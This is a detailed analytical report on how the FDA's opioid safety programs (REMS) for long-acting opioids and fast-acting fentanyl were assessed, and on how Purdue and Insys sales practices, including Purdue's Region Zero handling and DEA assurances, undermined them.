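In July 2016, the FDA objected to the 36-month assessment and asked for different data sources and new analyses, only five weeks before the manufacturers submitted the next assessment. The FDA had still not finished reviewing that one when the 60-month assessment arrived in June 2017. It decided to send its comments on both together, and sent them two months late.

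The Inspector General's office found that the manufacturers therefore could not address the faults in the 48-month assessment until the 72-month one. For example, the FDA objected in its 48-month review to the source of participants for the patient survey, but by the time the manufacturers received the objection, they had already carried out the 60-month survey with the same source.

The companies were not responsible for the five-week gap, but they had some earlier warning. Starting with the 24-month assessment, FDA reviewers had doubted the companies' claims of reduced harm and said more data was needed. The FDA told the Inspector General that complex assessments can take longer than its six-month target. That fairly explains one late review, but the FDA cannot correct an annual program from one year to the next if reviews regularly take more than a year.

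Heyward and colleagues recommended that the FDA publish REMS assessments automatically, except for highly sensitive commercial details. Automatic publication would have let outside researchers point out the flaws in the surveys while the companies were still using them. Instead, the researchers who asked for the records in 2012 received them only as the program was about to change.

### The 2018 change of goal

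In its review of the 60-month assessment, the FDA first changed what it expected of the overdose and misuse figures, writing that their purpose was to monitor national trends, not to assess the effect of the REMS. It asked the manufacturers to stop comparing harm before and after the program and comparing long-acting with immediate-release opioids. It also concluded that it could not determine whether the program was meeting its goal.

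In September 2018, the program expanded to other opioid painkillers, and its goal changed from reducing serious harm to educating prescribers and other health workers about treating and monitoring pain. Its courses were now for nurses and pharmacists as well as prescribers.

The Inspector General's office objected that education is measurable but does not necessarily reduce misuse. Two studies that FDA staff described at the 2020 workshop support this. In Washington State, the Group Health system combined online training with new prescribing policies, performance tracking and financial incentives. Opioid doses fell further than in a comparison group, but the program did not appear to reduce overdoses beyond a modest decline already under way.

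The other study randomly assigned 53 primary care clinicians to electronic decision tools alone or to the tools plus individual education, nurse support and a patient registry. Patients in the second group were more likely to have their doses reduced or stopped. But lower prescribing can also be a poor proxy for reduced harm. A follow-up found that patients who had come off opioids, mostly because of misuse, then had fewer primary care visits and no increase in referrals for addiction treatment.

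At the same workshop, an official asked the panel whether there was evidence that a given improvement in doctors' knowledge leads them to prescribe better, an assumption the program had relied on for eight years.

The FDA changed the goal openly, and the manufacturers had reported their poor training numbers, so the change was not evasion on their part. But a duty is easier to evade when its goal is a proxy. A company could fill its courses, report the attendance accurately and meet the goal, even if its own sales data showed that the doctors who attended were prescribing as dangerously as before. Under the original goal, the company would at least have had to explain the overdoses.

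In January 2020, the FDA responded that Johns Hopkins researchers "erroneously state that FDA abandoned efforts" to evaluate the program's effect on prescribers and patients, according to FDAnews' *FDA Fires Back at Study Critiquing Opioid REMS Strategy* (2020). The agency was partly right, since its 2018 approval letter told the manufacturers to study prescribing and patient outcomes, with a control group so that they could attribute any change to the courses. But the FDA had removed the consequence of failing to find an effect. Staff now called the reduction of harm an "aspirational goal", and the program could meet its formal objectives without reducing harm.

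### The dispute over compulsory training

The advisers who met in 2016 favoured compulsory training, as the 2010 panel had. But they recognised that requiring it under the REMS law would be difficult, and preferred to tie the requirement to DEA registration or state medical licences. In 2020 the Inspector General's office recommended that the FDA use its existing REMS powers to require the training.

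The FDA refused, saying that a compulsory program would need restrictions like those on fast-acting fentanyl, but on a far larger scale, and that some doctors might stop prescribing the drugs to patients who needed them. The Inspector General's office accepted that such a program could be burdensome. It suggested counting courses that most states already required for a medical licence, if the FDA approved their content.

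The FDA's concern about access was reasonable, but it had no good measurements of access, which was one of the six elements it had been unable to evaluate. Its critics also lacked evidence, since nobody had shown that the course they wanted to require for every prescriber worked. A mandatory program could have helped settle both questions if the FDA had started it in some regions a year before others, so that researchers could compare prescribing and access between them.

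Congress eventually tied training to DEA registration. The MATE Act, part of the Consolidated Appropriations Act of 2023, requires prescribers who apply for or renew a registration to have had at least eight hours of training on substance use disorders. The FDA says courses under the REMS can count towards the total. Because the duty falls on prescribers, drug companies don't have to enforce it.

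### What later assessments found

Shortly before the 2018 change, the manufacturers finally examined whether training affected prescribing. They looked up doctors who had completed courses from one large provider, Pri-Med, in a national database of dispensed prescriptions. After the course, these doctors prescribed slightly fewer opioids and were slightly less likely to combine them with benzodiazepines, sedatives that make an overdose more dangerous. But they still prescribed more opioids than the untrained doctors in the comparison group.

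FDA staff did not consider the result conclusive. The manufacturers had compared the trained doctors with their own past and with other doctors, but had not compared the changes in the two groups, as a difference-in-differences study would. The database included few characteristics on which to match doctors, and some doctors in the comparison group might have taken a similar course elsewhere. Still, the work showed that the link was technically possible. The manufacturers also found that insurance claims could provide a large enough sample to study overdoses.

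Under the new program, the manufacturers first proposed a more sophisticated study of the same kind. They then reviewed the many state policies and rival courses that had appeared since 2016, and told the FDA that these would probably create insurmountable challenges for the study. The agency called the December 2020 workshop to discuss how to proceed.

Just over 100,000 health workers completed a course in roughly the first year of the new program, up to May 2020, more than the old program had reached in its first five years. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the new total included nurses and pharmacists, whom the old target did not count. About 60,000 of those who completed a course under the new program were licensed to prescribe controlled drugs.

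The FDA has since added a requirement that does not depend on teaching doctors. Since March 2025, manufacturers have had to supply pharmacies, on request, with prepaid envelopes for patients to send back unused opioids. The effect of the courses may now be harder to isolate than it was in 2012, because as prescribers renew their DEA registrations under the MATE Act, researchers will have fewer untrained prescribers to use as a comparison group.

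## The fentanyl program, which relied on the manufacturers' own data

The program for fast-acting fentanyl required anyone who prescribed the drugs to outpatients to complete training and enrol, and to renew both every two years. But for the program's first four years, neither the manufacturers nor the FDA measured whether patients were opioid-tolerant, which was the most important factor in their safety. When the manufacturers finally measured it, about two in five patients appeared not to be opioid-tolerant.

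### A check on paperwork

The FDA already knew this was the likely point of failure. An FDA briefing document (2018) describes two earlier safety plans, for the fentanyl brands Actiq and Fentora. By 2008 the agency had reports of deaths among patients who took these drugs for migraine or back pain, and doctors were prescribing Fentora to more and more people who were not opioid-tolerant. Fentora's manufacturer was then asking for permission to sell it for pain unrelated to cancer. The FDA's outside advisers voted 17 to 3 against the request and recommended registering doctors and patients. The 2011 program followed from that meeting.

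Its main safeguard was a computer check. When a pharmacist entered a prescription, the pharmacy insurance claims system confirmed that the doctor had enrolled and that the patient's signed agreement was on file. A new patient could receive up to three prescriptions in the first ten working days before the agreement was on file. The check did not cover the patient's tolerance to opioids, for which the program relied on the doctor's signature.

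In November 2013 the FDA weakened the statement that doctors signed. The original form said "My patient is opioid tolerant", followed by the qualifying doses. The new one began "I understand that patients considered opioid tolerant are", followed by the same doses. Doctors now had to attest only that they understood the definition, even if the patient did not meet it. Rollman, Heyward and colleagues found in *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* (2019) that the manufacturers and some enrolled doctors had complained that the old wording restricted clinical judgment. The FDA maintained that nobody's responsibilities had changed, but acknowledged in 2018 that it did not know how the new wording had affected prescribing to patients without tolerance.

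### What the manufacturers supplied

The manufacturers reported to the FDA as a consortium. The assessment plan called for enrolment figures, counts of approved and rejected prescriptions, pharmacy audits, adverse event reports and surveys, none of which would directly show whether a patient was opioid-tolerant. The table compares what the manufacturers supplied with what each goal needed. Its last column gives the verdicts from *Review of the sixth Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) Assessment Report* (Cerny and Harris, 2017), the FDA's review of the 60-month assessment.

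| Goal | Evidence that would test it | What the manufacturers supplied | Verdict at 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable patients only, including only opioid-tolerant ones | Each patient's opioid doses before the first fentanyl prescription | Surveys and adverse event reports, then pharmacy claims from 2016 | Not met |
| No unsafe switches between products | The dose before and after each switch | Surveys of prescribers, then counts of switches without reliable doses | Unknown |
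| No accidental exposure of children and others | Emergency department and death records | A few reports with many details missing | Unknown |
| Educated prescribers, pharmacists and patients | Tests of a representative sample | Surveys that most people did not answer | Partly met |

The mismatch was clearest when patients switched between fentanyl products. A doctor who switches a patient at the same dose can cause a fatal overdose, so the FDA needed to know how often that happened. In their 24-month assessment, submitted in December 2013, the manufacturers sent survey results on whether prescribers knew that switching was dangerous. The HHS Office of Inspector General reports that the FDA also found the data disorganised, and that the adverse event reports lacked the clinical details needed to judge tolerance or switching.

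The same assessment contained a warning about off-label use. Only 59 percent of the prescribers surveyed and 47 percent of the pharmacists appeared to know the approved use, breakthrough cancer pain. The FDA's reviewer could not tell whether the other prescribers didn't know the approved use or were ignoring it. The survey counts suggest that many were ignoring it. According to Rollman and colleagues, 119 of the 302 prescribers said they prescribed the drugs for chronic pain unrelated to cancer, and 5 did not know. The remaining 178 make up 59 percent of the sample, the same share reported as knowing the approved use, so that figure probably came from a question about what doctors prescribed the drugs for.

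A year later the manufacturers offered adverse event reports as evidence on tolerance and switching, although such reports do not normally record either. In August 2015, the FDA told them to analyse pharmacy claims instead and gave them explicit instructions. The results, submitted in 2016 as part of the 48-month assessment, suggested that 42 percent of patients had not been opioid-tolerant when they first received one of the drugs. Between 17 and 20 percent had switched products, but without reliable dose data nobody could tell which switches were dangerous.

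By the 60-month assessment, the companies had repeated the tolerance analysis for each product, and the share of patients without tolerance ranged from 35 to 55 percent. The FDA ran its own analysis of adverse events and found that abuse and other serious outcomes had become more common per prescription since the program began. It later discovered that those numbers were inflated, but told the Inspector General's office that its conclusions still held. In December 2017, almost six years after approval, the FDA concluded that the program was not meeting its overall goal or most of its objectives.

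### How firm the figures are

Rollman and colleagues give 51 percent (12,916 of 25,322 patients) for the same assessment, rather than 42 percent. The difference probably depends on whether the analysis includes patients with no earlier record of any prescription in the database. Some of these patients were new to opioids, but others may have used pharmacies that the database did not cover. When the manufacturers excluded them from one version of the analysis, the share with a recent opioid prescription rose from 63 to about 75 percent. The same adjustment would lower the share without tolerance from 51 to about 42 percent. If that explains the difference, the FDA was using the figure more favourable to the program.

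Both numbers also depend on inferring tolerance from claims, and some of the FDA's own epidemiologists felt "strongly" that claims could not establish it, as Cerny and Harris record. A claim shows that a pharmacy dispensed a drug but not whether the patient took it, and people often take painkillers only as needed. The database also left out drugs given in hospital. The FDA asked the manufacturers to validate their method, which might either find evidence of tolerance missing from the claims or confirm that doctors were ignoring the rule. The true share would still be alarming unless it were far lower than 42 percent, because at any dose the drug can stop the breathing of a patient without tolerance.

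The figures on deaths are much weaker. The 48-month assessment listed 291 deaths associated with the drugs, of which the Inspector General's office says "as many as 57 percent" may have involved off-label use. Only 3.9 percent, about 11 deaths, were known to involve off-label use. For another 53.5 percent, about 156 deaths, the reports did not give the reason for the prescription, so the 57 percent is better evidence of poor reporting than of deaths from off-label prescribing. Many people who take these drugs are also dying of cancer, so a death after taking one may be unrelated to the drug.

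The 72-month assessment, submitted in 2018, contained 568 reports of death, overdose, addiction or exposure of a child. None recorded that the patient lacked opioid tolerance, but the FDA warned that the reports had too many gaps for this to be evidence of appropriate prescribing.

### Good test scores and no violations

Rollman and colleagues worked from 4,877 pages of assessments, FDA reviews and letters obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The team overlaps with the Johns Hopkins group that reviewed the long-acting opioid program and shares some of its interests. Another author was a senior FDA official from 2014 to 2017, while the agency was reviewing several of these assessments.

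The main finding is that survey answers did not match what pharmacies dispensed. At 60 months, 92 percent of prescribers correctly answered that the drugs are unsafe for patients without opioid tolerance, well above the 65 percent that the FDA and the manufacturers had agreed to treat as adequate. Yet in the claims data for the same assessment, over a third of the patients receiving each product lacked that tolerance.

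Part of the explanation may lie in which prescribers answered the survey. Across five rounds, 5.8 percent of those contacted completed it, for which they received $125. The manufacturers closed each round after about 300 replies, which partly explains the low rate but also favoured the prescribers who answered fastest. Possibly, though, the answers were honest and knowledge made little difference to prescribing. At 48 months, a third of prescribers said they used the drugs for chronic pain unrelated to cancer. Their reasons included that the drugs worked, that they worked fast and that other medicines had failed, and more training would not have changed those reasons.

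The program's rules listed prescribing to a patient without tolerance as a violation, and the manufacturers could warn, suspend or remove the prescriber. From the 24-month assessment onwards, they reported finding no such case, although their own claims analysis for the 48-month assessment counted thousands of patients who appeared to lack tolerance. Through the 60-month assessment, they did not report removing any doctor for inappropriate prescribing.

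The manufacturers looked for violations mainly in calls to the program's help line, reports from its contractors and other information that happened to reach them. Doctors were unlikely to call and report their own violations. The claims analysis used anonymous records, so the companies could not simply have drawn a list of names from it. But they also ran a database of every enrolled prescriber and patient, which they could have used to choose doctors to audit. Five years into the program, Cerny and Harris criticised the "passive nature" of the search.

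### Pooled data

The consortium's assessments combined the results for all its members' products, which can hide one product's bad results among better ones. Suppose five companies each have 1,000 patients, and the share of unsuitable patients is 10 percent at four companies and 60 percent at the fifth. The pooled rate is 20 percent. A regulator who sees only that figure would probably send more training material to everyone, because it doesn't show that most of the unsuitable patients are at one company.

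The FDA first asked for tolerance figures by product on November 10, 2016, nearly five years after it approved the program. Each company sent its results to the FDA separately in June 2017. The agency did not ask for adverse events by product until December 2017.

The separate figures showed that every product had a high share of patients without tolerance, so the pooled number had been a fair summary on this point. The adverse event data were harder to interpret because each product averaged only 7 to 31 cases a quarter in the largest source. Most products followed the trend for the class.

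The pooled assessments did obscure a difference in sales between brands. Data presented at a public meeting in August 2018, from the FDA and the federal agency that runs Medicare, showed prescriptions for one brand, Subsys, jumping while those for other fentanyl products fell, according to Pink Sheet's *Subsys Makes A Bad Impression On FDA REMS Panel Members*. A sales jump does not prove misconduct, but a regulator can use it to decide which company to question first. The FDA could have seen this one without the consortium's help because it had its own access to commercial prescription data.

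A single enrolment system is worth having because it saves work for doctors and pharmacies, but companies do not have to pool their results to use one. A shared program can collect data once and still report it separately for each product.

### An independent study of Medicare claims

The best evidence that the program changed prescribing came from records the manufacturers did not hold. In *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program*, Fleischman, Auth and colleagues (2019) used prescription claims from Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older and some disabled Americans. The claims covered 99,601 prescriptions for fast-acting fentanyl for 10,472 patients between 2010 and 2014. The study was independent of the manufacturers but not of the FDA, because Auth worked there and was the associate director named on the agency's 60-month review.

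The researchers used interrupted time series analysis, which deals with a problem that had undermined the before-and-after comparisons for long-acting opioids, namely that prescribing was already falling. The method fits a line to the monthly figures from before a program and extends it to predict what would have happened without the program. It then measures how far the real figures depart from that line. In its simplest form, the equation is:

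Y = a + b·t + c·P + d·P·(t − s)

Here Y is the number of prescriptions in month t, and s is the month the program starts. P is 0 before the program starts and 1 afterwards. b is the trend before the program, c is the jump when it starts, and d is the change in the trend.

Suppose prescriptions have been falling by one a month and the old trend predicts 99 for the month the program starts. If the actual number is 74, then c is −25. If prescriptions then rise by two a month instead of falling by one, d is +3, and within nine months they are above the old trend. Comparing average prescriptions before and after the program started could miss both the drop and the recovery.

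Prescribing of fast-acting fentanyl followed a similar course. It had been falling by 1.0 percent a month, dropped by 26.7 percent when the program began in March 2012, and then rose by an average of 2.0 percent a month. Most of the rise came after the first year and coincided with the growth of Subsys. The number of doctors prescribing the drugs stayed low, so each was writing more prescriptions on average.

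The results on tolerance were better. Before the program, about 30 percent of first prescriptions went to patients without known tolerance. That share fell immediately by 22.5 percent, or about six percentage points, and continued to fall by about 2 percent a month. The program therefore seems to have done some good on its most important safety condition.

The program did not steer the drugs towards cancer patients, however. In the main analysis, prescriptions fell by 27 percent both for patients with cancer and for those without, so the program discouraged the approved use as much as any other. Over the whole period, 72 percent of prescriptions went to people with no cancer diagnosis in that calendar year. In the five years of records that Rollman and colleagues examined, the FDA never asked the manufacturers for a claims analysis of how many prescriptions went to people without cancer.

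The method's main weakness is that it cannot separate the program's effects from those of anything else that happened at the same time. The researchers checked for this by looking at all opioid prescriptions, which did not change suddenly in March 2012. A general shift in attitudes is therefore unlikely to have caused the drop, but the check is less useful for the later trends, because overall opioid prescribing began to decline after that date.

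### Why both sets of figures can be right

The improvement in the Medicare study is compatible with the poor result in the manufacturers' analysis, because the share of patients lacking tolerance can fall by a fifth and still be far too high. But the Medicare study put that share at about 30 percent before the program, while the manufacturers' analysis put it at 42 percent or more during the program. Three differences between the studies could explain this gap.

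The manufacturers' data and the Medicare study covered different populations. The manufacturers used a commercial database that covered 86 percent of prescriptions from retail pharmacies, regardless of who paid for them. The Medicare study covered one insurer, and 79 percent of its fentanyl prescriptions went to people under 65, most of whom would have qualified for Medicare through disability. These patients may be more likely to have taken opioids for years.

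The periods also differed. The Medicare data ran from 2010 to 2014, including more than two years before the program started. The manufacturers' analysis covered only February 2012 to October 2015, although the database went back to 2003. The analysis therefore had almost no baseline and could not show whether the program had made things better or worse. The FDA asked for a comparison with earlier years only after it had seen the 42 percent figure.

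The studies also defined tolerance differently. The manufacturers generally required at least seven continuous days of a sufficient opioid dose immediately before the fentanyl prescription. Fleischman and colleagues averaged each patient's doses over periods of 7, 14, 30, 60 and 90 days, and counted a patient as tolerant if any of those averages was high enough. Someone who filled a month's supply of a strong opioid 50 days before receiving fentanyl, and ran out 20 days before, could therefore count as tolerant in the Medicare study but not in the manufacturers'. The manufacturers' definition is stricter and closer to the drug's label, so more patients count as at risk under it.

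Medicare claims had the same gaps as the manufacturers' claims, since neither shows what patients actually took. But researchers using Medicare claims could choose the period, the definition and the comparison without asking the companies. Nobody did this in time. The researchers obtained the data in April 2017 and published in March 2019, seven years after the program began. Regulators get little use from an independent source unless they arrange for someone to analyse it.

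### When control of data becomes evasion

A company that controls the evidence about its own program can decide where to look, what counts as a problem, how finely to break down the results and when to submit them. It can defeat the purpose of a reporting requirement without falsifying any data, by repeatedly submitting evidence that it knows can't be used to answer the regulator's question.

The fentanyl manufacturers repeatedly sent such evidence, but it is harder to establish what they knew and intended. The FDA had set the assessment plan. When it finally specified the analysis it wanted, the companies produced one within about nine months, and the result counted heavily against them. They would probably not have done that if they had been intent on concealment.

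Other episodes look more like foot-dragging, though they do not prove evasion. In 2014 the FDA asked for a survey question on why doctors prescribed the drugs for non-cancer pain. The next assessment did not include it, and the FDA asked again. The agency also told the companies to contact doctors who had let their enrolment lapse, because it worried that the program might be making the drugs too hard to obtain. The companies replied that further outreach was "unwarranted", and agreed only after a second request.

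More seriously, pooling lets a company conceal what it knows. A company whose own sales records show that it is seeking out unsuitable patients can sign a joint assessment in which every figure is accurate. The consortium then meets its duty to report, though the company has not disclosed those records. Insys, the maker of Subsys, belonged to this consortium while its executives were bribing doctors to prescribe the drug. The pooled assessments did not cause that crime, but they also did not require Insys to report anything that would have exposed it.

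### The redesign and the patient registry

In March 2019 the FDA announced that it would require changes, and in December 2020 it approved the new program. Under the rules in FDA's *Questions and Answers*, doctors had to document the patient's tolerance with every outpatient prescription, which restored and strengthened what the form had lost in 2013. Pharmacists had to verify that tolerance before dispensing, and could consult their own records or the state databases that track prescriptions for controlled drugs. The manufacturers do not run those databases, so the program had an outside check on the doctor's word for the first time.

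The other major change was a registry of every outpatient who received the drugs. Doctors had to enrol each patient and report the end of treatment and any misuse, abuse, addiction or overdose. The FDA told the Inspector General's office that the registry would also record each patient's doses and type of pain, so that the agency could at last monitor unsafe switches and off-label use. But the registry was still part of the manufacturers' program, and it relied on doctors to report harm that their own prescribing might have caused.

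The FDA also changed the program's goals. The new goals focused on tolerance and no longer said that only "appropriate patients" should receive the drugs. The agency explained that the program was never meant to prevent off-label prescribing as such, but the Inspector General's office worried that doctors would take the omission as approval. The FDA also dropped unsafe switches from the goals because its advisers thought they were rare. The Inspector General's office recommended using the registry to monitor both off-label prescribing and unsafe switches.

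The new program took full effect on March 29, 2021, according to FDA's *Changes to the TIRF REMS Implemented on March 29, 2021*. Prescriptions from retail pharmacies had already fallen from 167,000 in 2010 to 40,000 in 2017, and the FDA could not say how much of that was due to safer prescribing, insurance or the burden of the program. In August 2024, the manufacturers announced that they would stop making the drugs, a decision the FDA said it had not requested. This left little time to evaluate the new program. Fewer than 150 patients were still taking the drugs, too few to reveal much about rare harms, and the FDA's notice gives no findings from the registry.

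## Sales practices that worked against the safety programs

The assessments for the two opioid programs covered training, surveys and prescribing, but not how the manufacturers sold their drugs. Sales staff at two of the companies encouraged the kind of prescribing the programs aimed to reduce. Purdue, the maker of OxyContin, kept sending sales representatives to doctors it had good reason to suspect of supplying the illegal market. Insys, the maker of the fentanyl spray Subsys, bribed doctors to prescribe it.

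The evidence against Purdue varies in strength. The company's affiliate pleaded guilty in 2007 and Purdue itself in 2020, and each agreed to a set of facts. Prosecutors also described conduct that Purdue did not admit in detail, and some that it denied.

### The OxyContin label and the 2007 plea

When the FDA approved OxyContin in December 1995, the label stated that the tablet's delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". Purdue had no clinical study showing that OxyContin was less addictive or open to abuse than other painkillers, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Virginia's *Agreed Statement of Facts* (2007), which the company and prosecutors signed. Purdue's trials showed only that OxyContin taken every 12 hours was as safe and effective as ordinary oxycodone taken every six. The slow release also depended on swallowing the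 tablet whole. *Understanding the demographics of the opioid overdose death crisis* explains that crushing it delivers the full dose at once.

The FDA shares responsibility for that sentence because it approved the label, although its internal reviews were more cautious. One included the comment "I would not allow a 'better' claim", and another included the advice that "care should be taken to limit competitive promotion". Some Purdue supervisors and employees knew of these reviews.

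Purdue had a commercial reason to exaggerate what the sentence meant. In early 1995 it had commissioned focus groups with 40 doctors on using OxyContin for non-cancer pain, which identified the potential for abuse as the drug's biggest drawback. From the drug's approval until June 2001, some supervisors and employees promoted it as less addictive than other painkillers, "with the intent to defraud or mislead". Sales representatives told some doctors that the label meant OxyContin caused no "buzz" and could "weed out" addicts. Some also said that it was hard to extract the oxycodone for injection, although Purdue's own study had recovered about 68 percent of it by crushing a tablet in water and drawing the liquid through cotton.

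Purdue also made misleading use of a study of OxyContin in osteoarthritis patients. Its staff helped to draft a journal article suggesting that patients on low doses could stop suddenly without withdrawal symptoms. In February 2001 an internal review listed 11 patients in the study with possible withdrawal symptoms. An employee asked whether to write this up or whether it would "add to the current negative press", and a supervisor decided against writing it up. Between that review and the end of June, Purdue gave its sales representatives another 10,615 copies of the article. In August 2026, Retraction Watch's *JAMA journal won't retract oxycodone paper despite author request, citing no 'falsification'* reported that the journal had refused to retract the article, despite a request from a group of clinicians that at first included two of the original authors.

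In a 2003 report, GAO found that Purdue had marketed OxyContin aggressively, especially for pain unrelated to cancer. That year the DEA judged that the marketing had "very much exacerbated" abuse, according to *Pills and the damage done*. This was the agency's opinion, and it did not measure how much of the abuse the marketing had caused. *Harmful Marketing* repeats figures on the sales force that the physician Art Van Zee published in 2009. The number of representatives rose from 318 to 671. Their average salary was $55,000, and annual bonuses ranged from $15,000 to $240,000, so representatives who sold the most could earn bonuses of over four times the average salary.

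In May 2007 the Purdue Frederick Company, an affiliate of Purdue Pharma, pleaded guilty to misbranding, or selling a drug with false or misleading labelling or promotional material. Three executives pleaded guilty to a lesser version of the offence. *The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc. and Top Executives Plead Guilty* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Virginia, 2007) stated that the executives had admitted the company's fraudulent marketing. But they pleaded guilty only as the officers responsible, and the federal district court there noted that prosecutors had not charged them with personal knowledge or intent. The pleas therefore prove that the company deceived people, but not how much its leaders knew.

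### Admissions and allegations in the 2020 case

In November 2020 Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty to three felony conspiracies. It admitted the facts in Schedule A, about four pages of the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement with Purdue Pharma L.P.* (2020). The department's 92-page charging document, the *Information*, quotes many internal emails. Purdue did not agree to every detail in it, so anything beyond Schedule A is the prosecutors' account. The accompanying civil *Settlement Agreement* contains further allegations, which Purdue denied except where they overlap with its admissions.

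Purdue admitted to a conspiracy against the DEA that ran from May 2007 to March 2017. The official start date is the month of the company's first guilty plea, probably because the earlier settlement covered conduct before then, since warnings about some of the doctors in the case date back to 2002. For five years after the first plea, Purdue was also under a corporate integrity agreement, a set of compliance promises to the HHS Office of Inspector General. The office closed the agreement in January 2013, more than five years after the conspiracy began.

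### The Abuse and Diversion Detection program

Purdue set up its Abuse and Diversion Detection program in 2002. Sales representatives and other field staff had to report any sign that a doctor might be supplying drugs for abuse. The signs included long queues for prescriptions, patients who travelled far, very brief appointments and unlicensed people signing prescriptions.

Senior employees then reviewed each report alongside the doctor's prescribing history, licences and notes from sales visits, and decided whether representatives should keep visiting. If they decided against it, the doctor went on a list called Region Zero. The program's rules also provided for notifying medical regulators or the police where appropriate.

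According to the prosecutors, Purdue received reports or reviewed data on about 6,500 prescribers and pharmacies between 2007 and 2018. The program ended sales visits to many of them. But Purdue admitted that it had enough information on more than 100 providers to stop visiting them and report them to the DEA, and failed to do so.

The case of one Nevada doctor, whom prosecutors call Prescriber-1, passed through every stage of the program with little effect. In October 2009 a sales representative reported a pharmacist's complaint that the doctor's patients were selling their prescriptions, but the sales visits continued. In June 2010 another pharmacist said the doctor was known as the "Candyman" for putting every patient on the highest possible dose. Purdue then learned that a nurse without authority to prescribe was writing prescriptions in the doctor's absence, and in August it put the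 doctor on the Region Zero list.

Five days later a marketing executive asked whether the company could still send this doctor savings cards, which reduce what patients pay for a prescription. A senior employee in the detection program replied that Purdue had sent them to Region Zero doctors before, "depending on the circumstances". The following August, a sales representative noticed competitors visiting the doctor and asked to resume visits. Purdue agreed in October 2011. One draft justification was that the doctor now wrote far fewer opioid prescriptions. Purdue visited the doctor about 371 times after the first warning and never told the DEA.

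The table gives the prosecutors' account of five more of the ten prescribers they described. The last column shows Purdue's revenue from each prescriber's OxyContin prescriptions after the company first had reason to suspect them.

| Prescriber | What Purdue had learned | What Purdue did | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, New York | A pharmacist doubted the prescriptions, and a former employee said "drug addicts" had followed the doctor to a new practice | Dropped a recommendation to stop visits and tell the DEA within hours | $0.8 million |
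| 3, Alabama | Police were investigating, and the doctor wrote 5,000 to 6,000 opioid prescriptions a month | Continued visits until the doctor gave up his licence | $7 million |
| 6, Ohio | The medical board complained of patients on up to 24 of the strongest tablets a day | Stopped visits in 2009 and resumed in 2015 | $47.1 million |
| 7, Nevada | The doctor prescribed about twice as many opioids as any other primary care prescriber in the country | Stopped visits in 2013 and resumed in 2015 | $10.6 million |
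| 10, New York | Several internal audits had flagged the doctor | Stopped visits after a federal raid in 2014, but kept visiting colleagues at the same clinic | $25.8 million |

Courts later convicted six of the ten prescribers of offences involving illegal drug distribution, and prosecutors charged a seventh. The Information mentions no charges against the other three, so the suspicions about them may have been wrong. One Purdue employee objected that the company had only second-hand information about Prescriber-2. That would have been a fair reason not to accuse the doctor of a crime, but Purdue did not need proof of a crime to stop advertising to the doctor. Ending the sales visits would not have prevented the doctor from treating patients in pain.

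Purdue also had unusually good evidence that the program was identifying the right doctors. In August 2010 it replaced OxyContin with a version that was harder to crush, and so harder to snort or inject. This gave people who abused the drug a reason to switch, while patients who swallowed their tablets whole had little reason to. Purdue's analysts found that prescriptions from Region Zero doctors fell by about two-thirds. The company kept collecting revenue from the remaining third and took no significant steps to report the doctors.

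### Assurances to the DEA and manufacturing quotas

By law, companies that make strong opioids must register with the DEA every year and maintain effective controls against diversion. Purdue could cite the detection program as its control. According to prosecutors, two of its senior employees described the program to DEA staff in April 2011, and Purdue told the agency again in October and December that it was effective. The company also resumed its visits to Prescriber-1 that October.

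Purdue's program had reporting rules, reviews and the Region Zero list, and an inspector who asked for evidence of them would have found plenty. But Purdue misled the DEA about what it did with the results. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Pleads Guilty to Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies*, Purdue admitted representing the program as effective while it marketed opioids to more than 100 providers it had good reason to believe were diverting them.

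The same doctors' prescriptions helped Purdue get permission to make more opioids. The DEA limits how much of each strong opioid companies may make in a year, based on the country's legitimate needs, which it estimates partly from the companies' own sales data. Purdue presented its figures as medical sales, and admitted not telling the DEA that Region Zero doctors had written over 1.4 million of the OxyContin prescriptions.

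Suppose a company sells 100 units of a drug and suspects that 10 of them go to the illegal market. If it reports all 100 as medical need, the regulator may allow it to make another 100 next year. The company could correct the error because it has a list of the doctors it suspects, but the regulator can't because it sees only the total.

Purdue's conduct meets the definition of evasion for its duty to control diversion. The duty was binding, and Purdue appeared to comply, knew that its conduct defeated the duty's purpose, and kept its registration and quotas. The plea did not address whether Purdue also evaded its REMS, although the REMS was in effect for almost five years of the period the plea covered.

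### Sales visits during the REMS

According to the civil allegations, Purdue adopted a sales plan called Evolve to Excellence on the advice of its consultants in 2013, a year after the REMS for long-acting opioids began. Under the plan, Purdue told its representatives to visit the highest prescribers of OxyContin at least 24 times a year. According to other allegations in the settlement, representatives earned more when the doctors they visited prescribed more OxyContin, and faced corrective plans if they missed their sales goals.

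Purdue denied the civil allegations, but the criminal case supports part of this account. In the Information, prosecutors wrote that Purdue told its sales representatives to visit the most prolific prescribers repeatedly, even after its own analysts had found that these prescribers were the most likely to be diverting drugs. A doctor could therefore take one REMS course and then hear from a sales representative every two weeks.

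Purdue also studied its sales visits much more closely than anyone studied the training courses. It bought data on individual doctors' prescriptions, and its analysts found that doctors prescribed more of its drugs when representatives visited and less when the visits stopped. Some of that difference may reflect which doctors the company chose to visit. In their first five years, the REMS assessments did not link training to each doctor's prescribing.

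### Paid speakers and Practice Fusion

Purdue admitted that from 2009 to 2017 it paid two health care providers to speak and consult, partly to induce them to prescribe more of its opioids. Prosecutors describe one of them, a doctor, as such a poor speaker that executives discussed cancelling a talk to 400 people. Purdue still gave this doctor about 85 paid engagements and at least $476,000 in payments. When an internal audit flagged the doctor's high-dose prescribing in 2010, executives stopped the review, and one of them mentioned having had dinner with the doctor the night before. The other provider had told a sales representative that he or she would reconsider using Purdue's products if not hired as a speaker.

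Purdue also paid to influence doctors through their medical records software. Practice Fusion supplied this software free to tens of thousands of health care providers and sold drug companies sponsorship of its alerts, which appeared while a doctor was seeing a patient and suggested a test, a note or a treatment. In 2013 Practice Fusion proposed a tool to screen whether patients were suitable for long-term opioids, including whether they had any history of substance abuse. According to the prosecutors, Purdue wanted an alert that would increase sales, so it did not pursue that idea.

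In 2016 Purdue paid Practice Fusion $959,700 from the marketing budgets of its three long-acting opioids for services that included such an alert. According to *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Vermont, Purdue's chairman admitted in court that one purpose was to sell more of these drugs and that the company knew such payments were unlawful.

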